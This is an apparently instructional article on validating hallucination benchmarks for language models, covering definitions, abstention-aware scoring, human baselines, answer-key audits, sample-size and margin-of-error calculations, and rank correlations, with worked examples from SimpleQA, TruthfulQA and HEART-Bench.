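# Validating a hallucination benchmark: human answers, the accuracy ceiling and correlations between model rankings

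## What a hallucination benchmark measures and what has to be checked

A language model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or that is not supported by the source it should have relied on. A hallucination benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, for estimating how often that happens. Developers publish the scores and customers use them to compare models, so it matters whether a hallucination rate of 20%, for example, reflects the model or defects in the test. To validate a benchmark, people answer a sample of the questions to find mistakes in the reference answers. They also judge some of the model's responses by hand to check the automatic scoring, and compare the benchmark's ranking of models with those from other benchmarks.

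One question in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for less clear replies. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is wrong, because any contradiction of the reference answer counts as wrong, even a hedged one. Telling the user to look it up online counts as an abstention.

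An item is a question and its reference answer, and the answer key is the full set of reference answers. The grader sorts the responses. It can be a rule, such as exact matching, or another language model that compares each response with the reference answer, as in SimpleQA.

### Recall and faithfulness

The Weghorst item is closed-book, meaning that the model answers from memory. In an open-book test, the model can use sources or a search tool. A faithfulness test gives the model a document and asks it to summarise the document or answer from it alone. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. A grader can catch this error by checking the summary against the article alone.

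An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text. The closed-book kind is usually called extrinsic, but definitions of it differ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses only the training data as the standard and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality.

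*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. A model that repeats this claim because it was common in its training texts has said something false but, under the stricter definition, has not hallucinated. Bang and colleagues therefore class TruthfulQA as a factuality benchmark. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) find no settled operational definition of hallucination in the field. Their own definition covers statements that a model makes without qualification and that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Two hallucination benchmarks can therefore classify the same response differently. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training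 data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and score responses against Wikipedia.

Recall and faithfulness scores can also rank models differently. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave the same 15 models a closed-book test and a document-grounding test. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% closed-book and 36.2% on grounding, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The percentages are not directly comparable across the tests, because the closed-book test kept only questions that five other models had failed, but the order of the two models still reverses from one test to the other.

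Such a reversal can arise because closed-book accuracy depends on how many obscure facts a model retained from training, while grounding depends on reading a long document correctly and adding nothing to it. Remembering more facts can even lower a model's grounding score, since a true fact supplied from memory is an error if the document does not contain it. A small model that sticks to the document may do well on grounding while failing most trivia questions. The scores alone do not show which of these general reasons applies to o3.

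### Scoring when a model may abstain

Because a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain, its hallucination rate can be defined in several ways. In an invented example, two models are tested on the same 1,000 items. Model A gets 700 right and 240 wrong, and abstains on 60. Model B gets 400 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 300.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Better |
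|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all items | 70% | 40% | A |
| Hallucination rate over all items | wrong / all items | 24% | 30% | A |
| Hallucination rate over attempted items | wrong / (correct + wrong) | 25.5% | 42.9% | A |
| Hallucination rate over items not answered correctly | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 80% | 50% | B |

Model A makes fewer false statements per question than Model B. But when it lacks the right answer, it makes one up four times in five, while Model B does so half the time. Model A is the better choice for a user who wants few errors in total, and Model B for one who wants a model to admit ignorance. Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators, so a rate means little unless its denominator is stated. Bang and colleagues divide by the attempted items, while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by the items not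 answered correctly, which include partly correct answers.

Accuracy can mislead in a different way. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini ahead by two points, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

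Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that has no information about someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it names a date, and no chance if it abstains.

One remedy is to give one point for a correct answer, deduct k points for a wrong one and give zero for abstaining. A model that is right with probability t then scores t − k(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only when t exceeds k/(1 + k). It should therefore answer when t is above 50% if k = 1, and above 90% if k = 9. Choosing k requires judging how much harm a false answer does, and Wei and colleagues concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

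Their alternative, the F-score, needs no such choice. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all items and accuracy on attempted items, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of items and the number attempted. Its weakness is that one more guess raises the F-score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure.

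A benchmark also has to report the share of abstentions alongside the hallucination rate, because by the definition of truthfulness that Lin and colleagues use, a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful.

### Two uses of human answers

People answer benchmark items either to audit the answer key or to provide a human baseline. In an audit, they answer without seeing the reference answers, so that errors in the key can be found. They should have search tools and plenty of time. Whenever an answer differs from the key, someone has to check the sources and decide whether the key or the person was wrong. A human baseline is the score of a stated group under stated conditions, measured for comparison with models. It is scored on the assumption that the key is correct.

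Suppose that the audit and the baseline each end in 94% agreement on 1,000 items. In the audit, the 60 mismatches are possible errors in the key. If a review finds that the reference answer was wrong in 25 of them, the key's estimated error rate is 2.5%. The ceiling, which is the score a perfect answerer could expect, is then about 97.5%, provided that the key has no errors in the other 940 items. In the baseline, all 60 mismatches count as human mistakes, so 94% describes how those people did in the time they had and does not limit what a model can score. The same people might have scored 15% on obscure trivia if they had worked from memory, even with a flawless key.

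Lin and colleagues used one participant's answers both to check the reference answers in TruthfulQA and to set a human baseline. The participant answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the evaluators marked 6% of the answers false. Lin and colleagues used the 6% to estimate how often an outsider would dispute the reference answers, and the remaining 94% as the human baseline. But an answer could be marked false because the participant was hasty or because the reference answer was wrong, so the 6% cannot fully measure both human error and disagreement with the reference answers. Lin and colleagues suspected that the participant's mistakes had inflated the apparent disagreement, which they judged too small to affect their main results because the gaps between the models they tested were generally larger.

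### Reliability and validity

The remaining checks borrow their names from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

- **Reliability** is how far a benchmark gives the same scores or ranking when someone repeats it or rewords its items.
- **Content validity** is how far the items represent all the important parts of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.
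- **Criterion validity** is agreement between the scores and a trusted standard, which for a hallucination benchmark means human judgement of the same responses.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same thing.
- **Discriminant validity** is weaker agreement with measures of different things, such as coding ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) groups the four kinds of validity under construct validity, which is whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Reliability does not guarantee any of them. For example, a benchmark with 200 wrong reference answers can produce the same ranking on every run while penalising models that answer those questions correctly.

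Convergent validity is harder to establish for language models than for people. Traditionally, a new test has to agree with an older, validated one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way. A weak correlation between two benchmarks may mean that one is bad, that both are, or that their makers defined the concept in different but equally defensible ways. The last explanation is plausible for hallucination, because researchers disagree about what counts as extrinsic.

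### Three correlation coefficients

Researchers usually report agreement between two benchmarks as a correlation, a number from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, five models might have the following hallucination rates on two tests, where rank 1 is the lowest rate.

| Model | Rate on test X | Rate on test Y | Rank on X | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 1 | 2 |
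| B | 12% | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 14% | 14% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 40% | 42% | 4 | 5 |
| E | 42% | 40% | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line. For each model, take its distance from the average on each test and multiply the two distances. Add up the products, then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

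Here that is 1,011.2 / 1,019.2, or 0.99.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. Without ties it reduces to a short formula, in which d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Five models make ten pairs. The tests rank two pairs, A and B and D and E, in opposite orders and the other eight in the same order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

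The same data give a Pearson's r of 0.99, a Spearman's rho of 0.8 and a Kendall's tau of 0.6. Pearson's r is so high because three models do well and two do badly on both tests, and that gap outweighs the disagreements within each group. Someone choosing between models A and B would learn more from the rank coefficients. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Bang and colleagues report a tau of 0.59 between two subtasks that both ask 13 models about things that do not exist, which corresponds to agreement on about four pairs in five. Because a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.6 indicate different degrees of agreement, a comparison between studies has to use the same coefficient.

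Five models are also very few. Of the 120 possible orders on test Y, eight would give a rho of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would reach that level about once in fifteen tries. The scores also have to run in the same direction before the correlation is computed, because an accuracy and a hallucination rate that rank the models identically from best to worst have a rank correlation of −1.

### The order of the checks

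The order of the checks matters because an early failure makes the later results unreliable. First, people answer a sample of the items. Reviewers sort the mismatches into errors in the answer key and errors by people, then use the key errors to estimate the ceiling and the headroom, which is the distance between a model's score and that ceiling. The grader is checked next, against a clean key, because a grader that correctly applies a wrong reference answer will look like a bad grader. Then the benchmark is run again, with the same items and with reworded ones, because a ranking that shifts from run to run cannot correlate strongly with anything. The ranking is worth comparing with those of other hallucination benchmarks only after these checks. The last step is to compare it with general ability and abstention rates, to find out whether the benchmarks agree about hallucination or only about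 which models are stronger or more likely to decline to answer.

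## Having people answer a sample of the items

An audit of the answer key and a human baseline begin with the same steps, though the details differ with the purpose. A researcher draws a sample of items, recruits people, tells them how to answer and collects their answers.

| Choice | Key audit | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People | Subject experts or careful researchers | The group with which readers will compare the model |
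| Tools | Anything that helps, except the reference answers | The same sources and tools as the model |
| Time | As much as an item needs | A stated limit, or a statement that there was none |
| Abstention | Yes, with a note of why the person found no answer | Yes, if the model may abstain |
| Scoring | A reviewer examines every mismatch with the key | The same grader as for the model |

One round of answers can serve both purposes only when these conditions are the same, for example on an open-book test with no time limit. The researcher can then correct the key and rescore the same answers.

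### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. Accuracy on the sample therefore estimates accuracy on the whole benchmark without any adjustment, and the researcher cannot favour items that look clear or interesting. However, the sample may include too few items on a small topic to estimate accuracy on that topic reliably. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are about medicine, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten of them.

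A stratified sample avoids this. The researcher divides the items into groups, or strata, such as topics or types of answer, and draws a fixed number from each. If small strata are over-represented as a result, the overall accuracy has to weight each stratum by its true share of the benchmark:

accuracy = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

N_h is the number of items in stratum h, N is the number of items in the benchmark, and p_h is people's accuracy on that stratum.

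Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew such a sample in *HEART-Bench*. Its 673 multiple-choice questions test whether a model can work out, from a fictional character's memories, how that character would respond to a situation, so it is not a hallucination benchmark. Experts wrote the reference answers by choosing and editing drafts from three families of models. Gemini drafts led to 497 of the answers, Claude drafts to 126 and GPT drafts to 50. To find out whether the origin of an answer affected human accuracy, the researchers took 50 items from each group, including all the GPT items. People scored 83.0%, 78.0% and 81.5% on the three groups. The average is 80.8%, or 82.0% when weighted by each group's share of the benchmark. The correction is small here because people did about equally well on each group. It would be large in a benchmark where they scored 95% on common facts and 60% on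 rare ones.

Peng and colleagues also selected the items without looking at the reference answers or at anyone's responses. Starting with the items that strong models got "wrong" is a quick way to find errors in the key, since many of them will be among those items, but such a sample overstates the share of errors in the benchmark.

### How many items

For a random sample of n independent items and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

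margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If researchers repeated the draw many times and added this margin on both sides of each result, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a margin of 3 percentage points near 90% accuracy, the sample needs about 384 items (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

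| Independent items | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±10.7 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | ±3.4 points |
| 384 | ±3.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

The number of items required depends on the accuracy itself. Near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, a margin of 3 points requires 1,067 items. The formula also treats the benchmark as a small sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. To describe only the 1,000 items in one benchmark, about 278 are enough for the same margin when accuracy is 90%, because the sample covers more than a quarter of them. An audit usually has this narrower aim, since it concerns the errors in one answer key.

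An audit also has to measure rare errors in the reference answers. If 2.5% of reference answers are wrong, a margin of error of 3 points is useless. Sampling 1,000 items from a much larger benchmark reduces the margin to about 1 point. With a sample of only 100, there is an 8% chance that the sample contains no errors.

The simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for accuracies near 100%. If people get 27 of 30 items right, it gives a range from 79% to 101%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 74% to 97%.

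Comparing people with a model takes more items than measuring people alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommend choosing the sample size by a power calculation. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of items per group is roughly

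n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If people are right 90% of the time and a model 85%, n is about 680. This assumes that the people and the model answer separate samples. If both answer the same items, fewer are usually enough, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and its effect on the difference partly cancels out.

### Several answers to the same item

Researchers often have several people answer each item, which produces many answers from few items. For *PsycheMME*, a benchmark of questions about videos of social situations, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had five people answer the same 300 randomly chosen questions. Of the 1,500 answers, 1,279 (85.27%) were correct. The paper reports no margin of error, but it can be calculated from these counts. The margin is about 1.8 points if all 1,500 answers are treated as independent, or about 4 points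 if only the 300 questions are.

The five people answered the same questions, so their answers are not independent. Most of them will probably miss a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer, and the fifth wrong answer adds little information to the first. If the sample happened by chance to contain many hard questions, all five scores would be lower. The scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%, but this narrow range does not make the baseline precise, because none of the five people saw any of the other 700 questions in the benchmark.

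The right margin lies between the two extremes. It depends on ρ, the correlation between two people's answers to the same item (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With m people per item, the answers are worth

effective answers = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, all 1,500 count. If ρ is 1, only 300 do. At 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, they are worth 500 and the margin is 3.1 points. The same formula shows how to spend a budget of 1,500 answers on a larger benchmark, again with 85.27% accuracy and ρ at 0.5:

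| Items | People per item | Effective answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 500 | ±3.1 points |
| 500 | 3 | 750 | ±2.5 points |
| 750 | 2 | 1,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | ±1.8 points |

More items are better than more answers per item for measuring average accuracy. But a single answer per item doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed, so repeated answers help an audit more than they help a baseline.

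Items can also depend on one another. PsycheMME draws its questions from 630 video episodes, and HEART-Bench from 64 situations. A faithfulness test often has several questions about one document, and a person who misreads the document may get all of them wrong. Drawing one or two questions from each of many documents therefore gives a smaller margin of error than drawing ten from each of a few.

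Breaking the result down by topic leaves few questions for each topic. Hu and colleagues report 79.43% human accuracy on the 35 questions about when to respond in a conversation. If only the questions count as independent, the margin of error is about 13 points.

### Choosing the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to capture the full range of ability among people who have the knowledge that everyday tasks require. With a large sample, researchers can also say what percentage of people a model outperforms.

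McCaslin and colleagues prefer to compare models with experts, because developers and governments in their field worry about models that can do what a specialist can.

Human accuracy on a hallucination benchmark depends on who answers the questions, and the right group to compare with a model depends on who would otherwise do the model's work. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of contract law questions correctly, while lawyers with a law library score 95% and other adults with a search engine score 40%. A law firm that wants to replace a lawyer's research should compare the model with the lawyers, while someone who cannot afford a lawyer and would otherwise search the web alone should compare it with the other adults.

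Experts are expensive, and their expertise is narrow. A general knowledge benchmark may need a cardiologist for one item and a football historian for the next. If each expert answers only the items in their own field, the panel gets a score that no single person could match. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose when they divide items this way, along with the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Their example disclosure describes an imaginary panel of 15 scientists, 13 of them based in the United States.

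Choosing people to audit the answer key is easier because they don't have to be representative, only accurate. Every mistake they make creates a mismatch that a reviewer has to investigate. On 400 items with a correct key, people who are right 95% of the time create 20 false alarms, compared with 80 for people who are right 80% of the time.

Four psychology undergraduates provided the human baseline for HEART-Bench and chose the reference answer 80.8% of the time. In a separate audit of 176 items, three experts chose it in 509 of 528 answers, or 96.4%. The two groups answered different samples, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

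Both kinds of study should use more than one participant, none of whom helped write the items. Lin and colleagues used only one participant for TruthfulQA, so their study cannot show how much the score would have differed with someone else.

### Setting the conditions

Burnell and colleagues propose that people in a baseline get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the model. On an open-book benchmark, the tools can matter most. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tested models on 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins spanning nearly a century. Leading models answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. AI agents given the bulletins averaged 34.1%. Converting the scanned pages into structured text raised the agents' scores by a relative 16.1% on average.

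Databricks AI Research also compared the agents with human annotators. In such comparisons, people given only the relevant pages have to read and calculate, while people given the whole collection also have to find the pages. Testing both settings shows how much accuracy people lose by having to search. The same person cannot answer the same question in both settings, because they would remember the pages. Instead, one group can answer the first half of the questions with only the relevant pages and the second half with the whole collection, while another group does the reverse.

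Comparing people's scores with and without the search is nearly useless if the sample is small. In an invented example, people answer 27 of 30 questions correctly when given the relevant pages and 21 of another 30 when they have to search the whole collection. The scores are 90% and 70%, but the margin of error on the 20-point difference is also about 20 points, so having to search might lower accuracy by almost nothing or by about 40 points.

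A time limit keeps the cost down and gives everyone the same chance, but it can make some errors caused by haste look like limits of ability. Peng and colleagues set no limit and let people revise their answers, though participants could answer before reading all the memories they had received. Recording the time spent on each item lets readers see whether slower answers were more accurate.

People paid a fixed sum per item earn more per hour if they rush. An hourly wage removes this incentive, and Peng and colleagues paid their students 10 US dollars an hour. A bonus for correct answers encourages care, but without a penalty for wrong answers it also encourages guessing, just as accuracy scoring does for models.

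A hallucination benchmark has to separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance for people as well as for models. Suppose someone knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 20. If they abstain on those 20, they score 80% and give no wrong answers. If they have to choose, they will guess about five correctly, which raises their accuracy to about 85% but leaves about 15 wrong answers. The instructions should therefore state whether people may abstain and how wrong answers count, in the same words that the model receives.

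People who look up answers during a closed-book test, or have a chatbot write them, ruin the human baseline. In an audit, an auditor who uses a chatbot needs to check its answers against a source, or they may copy an error that the chatbot shares with the models under test.

Some differences between the human and model tests remain even in a careful study. Peng and colleagues gave the students the same memories and options as the models, in the same order within each question, and never told them whether an answer was correct. But the wrong options in one question were the right answers for other characters in the same situation. Students who worked through all 150 questions could sometimes use this to rule out an option, while the models were given each question separately. Peng and colleagues warn that human accuracy may be slightly too high as a result.

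### Scoring and combining the answers

The same grader should mark the people's answers and the model's. People tend to write fragments and misspell words, while models tend to write full sentences with qualifications. If a researcher marks the people's answers generously by hand and an automatic grader marks the model's strictly, a gap of several points between their scores may come from the marking. If a person has to mark some of the answers, that person should not know whether a human or the model wrote them.

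When several people answer each item, the way their answers are combined can change the result by more than the margin of error. Peng and colleagues report three figures for the same four students and 150 items.

| Rule | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the four individual scores | 80.8% |
| Share of items that at least three of the four answered correctly | 82.0% |
| Share of items on which the correct option won the most votes | 91.3% |

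Under the last rule, a plurality vote, the group gets credit for 14 items on which two students chose the correct option and the other two chose different wrong ones. Another ten items ended in a tie, which Peng and colleagues counted as wrong. A wrong option got the most votes on only three items.

Voting helps because people who get a question wrong tend to make different mistakes, so the correct answer gets more votes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. The benefit disappears when people make the same mistake. Hu and colleagues found that, on 72 questions about timing, a vote among eight models was right 57.6% of the time, while the best single model scored 66.7%. On 21 of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the same wrong option. People who share a misconception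 would outvote a better-informed minority in the same way.

The average person's score is the best comparison for a single response from a model, and Peng and colleagues use it. The best model they tested scored 64.0% on the same items, 16.8 points below the average student and 27.3 points below the students' vote. Reporting only the vote would exaggerate the gap between the model and a typical person. A vote among people is a fair comparison for a vote among several runs of a model.

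In an audit, a vote helps decide which items to review first. An item on which most people agree on an answer other than the reference answer deserves review before one on which only one person differed from the reference. For short written answers, someone has to decide which responses mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", before counting the votes.

### Reporting the uncertainty

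A human baseline has two sources of chance, the items that the researcher happened to draw and the people who happened to take part. The formulas for the margin above deal only with the items. Peng and colleagues dealt with both by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data they already had:

1. Draw 150 items at random from the 150, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
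2. Draw four people from the four in the same way.
3. Calculate the average accuracy of the drawn people on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The resulting interval is 74.8% to 86.3%, about 6 points on either side of the average. Treating the 600 answers as independent would have given a margin of only 3.2 points.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because resampling the same four students, who scored between 76.0% and 86.0%, can never include anyone weaker or stronger. The interval also applies only to psychology undergraduates who responded to one university's call for participants, not to people in general.

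Peng and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56. This measure of agreement among several people is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the students picked the four options about equally often, a kappa of 0.56 would mean that two students chose the same option on about two thirds of the items.

The difference between people's and models' scores should have its own interval, calculated on the same items. In HEART-Bench, the gap is 16.8 points, with an interval of 7.3 to 26.2 points. In PsycheMME, the best model scored 85.7% on all 1,000 questions and people scored 84.8% on the 300 they answered, with both figures averaged over the same eight skills. That gap of less than one point, measured on different sets of questions, does not support a claim of superhuman performance.

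### What published baselines leave out

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies of human baselines for AI models. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, conducting and reporting a baseline, then applied it to each study. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

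McCaslin and colleagues write that human baselines often have too few participants. They add that researchers sometimes give people a shorter test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare, and that some developers report that a model is above the human average without defining who that average covers.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, turned good practice into a scoring system with 46 criteria and used it to rate 24 AI benchmarks. One criterion concerns human performance:

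| Points | What the benchmark's makers report |
|---|---|
| 0 | No human performance, and no explanation of why it does not apply |
| 5 | A passing mention, without a measurement or an explanation |
| 10 | A measurement, without an account of how they obtained it |
| 15 | A measurement and an account of how they obtained it |
| Not applicable | People cannot complete the task |

The account should include whether the people were experts or an average group. The score under this rule depends on disclosure, not on the quality of the study. A baseline from one person who answered ten items can get all 15 points if its makers describe it fully, while a careful study of 500 people without a method section gets ten. A full score means that readers have the information to judge the baseline, but they still have to look at the sample, the people and the conditions.

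### When to leave the human baseline out

Reuel and colleagues exempt tasks that people cannot complete. McCaslin and colleagues require an explanation and another point of comparison in such cases. For a hallucination benchmark, this could be an earlier model's score or the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions.

Few hallucination benchmarks contain tasks that are impossible for people, but nearly everyone would do badly at answering thousands of obscure questions from memory. The argument for omitting a closed-book baseline of this kind is that its result would be uninformative. A score of 5% would show that no one memorises an encyclopedia, which readers already know, and would not indicate how many false answers are acceptable from a model. An open-book baseline may be more useful, because a person with a search engine is a realistic alternative to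 asking the model. The benchmark's makers then have to say that the people had tools the model lacked.

Expense is a weaker excuse for omitting the human baseline, since a smaller sample with a wide, clearly stated margin of error is still informative. A benchmark without a baseline still needs an audit of its reference answers. A person who could never recall the date of an obscure treaty can look it up and compare it with the reference answer. A third annotator did this kind of check for a sample of SimpleQA questions.

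## Telling errors in the answer key from errors by people

The third annotator's answer differed from SimpleQA's reference answer on 56 of 1,000 questions. In each case, the annotator may have made a mistake, the reference answer may be wrong, the question may have more than one defensible answer, or the grader may have missed that two differently worded answers agree. Finding the cause is called adjudication. Only faults in the reference answer or the question count against the benchmark.

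### How to adjudicate a mismatch

The quickest checks come first, because they settle many cases without any research.

1. Compare the two answers. If they mean the same thing, the grader made the mistake.
2. Reread the question. If it asks for a month and a year and the person gave only the year, the person made the mistake.
3. Open the source that the person cited. If it contradicts the person's answer, the person misread it.
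4. Open the source behind the reference answer, then look for another that copies from neither. If the evidence supports only one of the two answers, the other is wrong. If it supports both, or if reliable sources contradict each other, the question is defective.

The researcher can correct a wrong reference answer. A question with two right answers needs a second reference answer or tighter wording, and a question on which reliable sources conflict usually has to be removed. A question with no valid answer may be worth keeping. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. One of its questions applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The auditors proposed keeping such questions and changing the reference answer to "N/A". In a hallucination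 benchmark, these questions would test whether a model abstains when it should.

Adjudicators should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the reference answer, because they may otherwise defer to the key. At least two people should judge each mismatch independently, since even specialists disagree. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals and fact-checkers review passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions. Earlier annotators had disagreed with one another or with a language model on nearly all of these passages. Pairs of medical professionals agreed 81% of the time on whether a passage contained an error, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. An audit therefore needs an "undecided" verdict, and its report should say how many items received it.

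### The audit of SimpleQA

SimpleQA's reference answers had passed one independent check before the audit. One annotator wrote a question and an answer and linked to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second annotator objected to it. They also required the two annotators' sources to come from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

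The third annotator then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions. The automatic grader, a ChatGPT model, accepted 944 of the answers (94.4%). Wei and colleagues examined the other 56 by hand.

| Cause of the mismatch | Items | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 | 1.5% |
| The third annotator's answer was incomplete | 7 | 0.7% |
| The third annotator's answer contradicted its own source | 6 | 0.6% |
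| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 | 2.8% |

Exactly half of the mismatches were the benchmark's fault. Treating all 56 as errors in the key would have doubled the estimated error rate.

Many of the 28 faulty items had problems other than a plainly wrong reference answer. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. On others, reputable sources disagreed, such as about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. A model that gives the year missing from the key is correct, but the grader will mark its answer as false.

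The 2.8% error rate has a Wilson interval of 1.9% to 4.0%. For the whole benchmark, that means about 121 faulty questions, with a plausible range of 84 to 174. Wei and colleagues round the rate to 3%.

### Errors hidden among the agreements

The estimate of 3% leaves out any faults in the 944 items that nobody inspected. The grader may have accepted some answers that did not match the key, although Wei and colleagues state that their estimate assumes it did not. The third annotator may also have given the same wrong answer as the key, which could easily happen if the annotators all consulted the same page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website helps only if that site did not copy the mistake.

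Checking a random sample of the agreements would give an estimate of these hidden errors. The full error rate is

error rate = d × e_d + (1 − d) × e_a

Here d is the share of items with a mismatch, e_d is the share of mismatches that come from a faulty item, and e_a is the share of agreements where the item is faulty. In SimpleQA, d is 5.6% and e_d is 50%. The published estimate amounts to setting e_a to zero.

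Suppose reviewers checked 200 of the 944 agreements and found two faulty items. Then e_a would be 1% and the full error rate would be 0.056 × 0.5 + 0.944 × 0.01, or 3.7%. The interval for two errors in 200 runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so the hidden errors could add between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points to the visible 2.8%. To show with 95% confidence that hidden errors add less than one point, reviewers would have to check about 280 agreements and find no errors. They would also have to use evidence the annotators hadn't used, such as official records instead of an encyclopedia, or they would repeat the same mistakes.

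Items that haven't been flagged as suspicious can also contain many errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset that records which of two chatbot replies people preferred. An automatic method flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs as suspicious. A Gemini model then found fault with the labels of 31.5% of the flagged pairs, but also with those of 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. These percentages are weak evidence about SimpleQA, because preferences are more subjective than dates or names and the judge was a model. But if the random pairs were typical, an audit of the flagged pairs alone would have missed most of the errors.

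Hidden errors are probably more common in benchmarks of long texts, where an annotator has to notice a false phrase among many true ones. In Cecil and Freedman's study, individual annotators found only about a fifth of the errors marked in the final reference labels. If three annotators each miss 80% of errors independently, all three will miss about half of them (0.8³ = 51%), so their agreement that a text has no errors is weak evidence that it has none.

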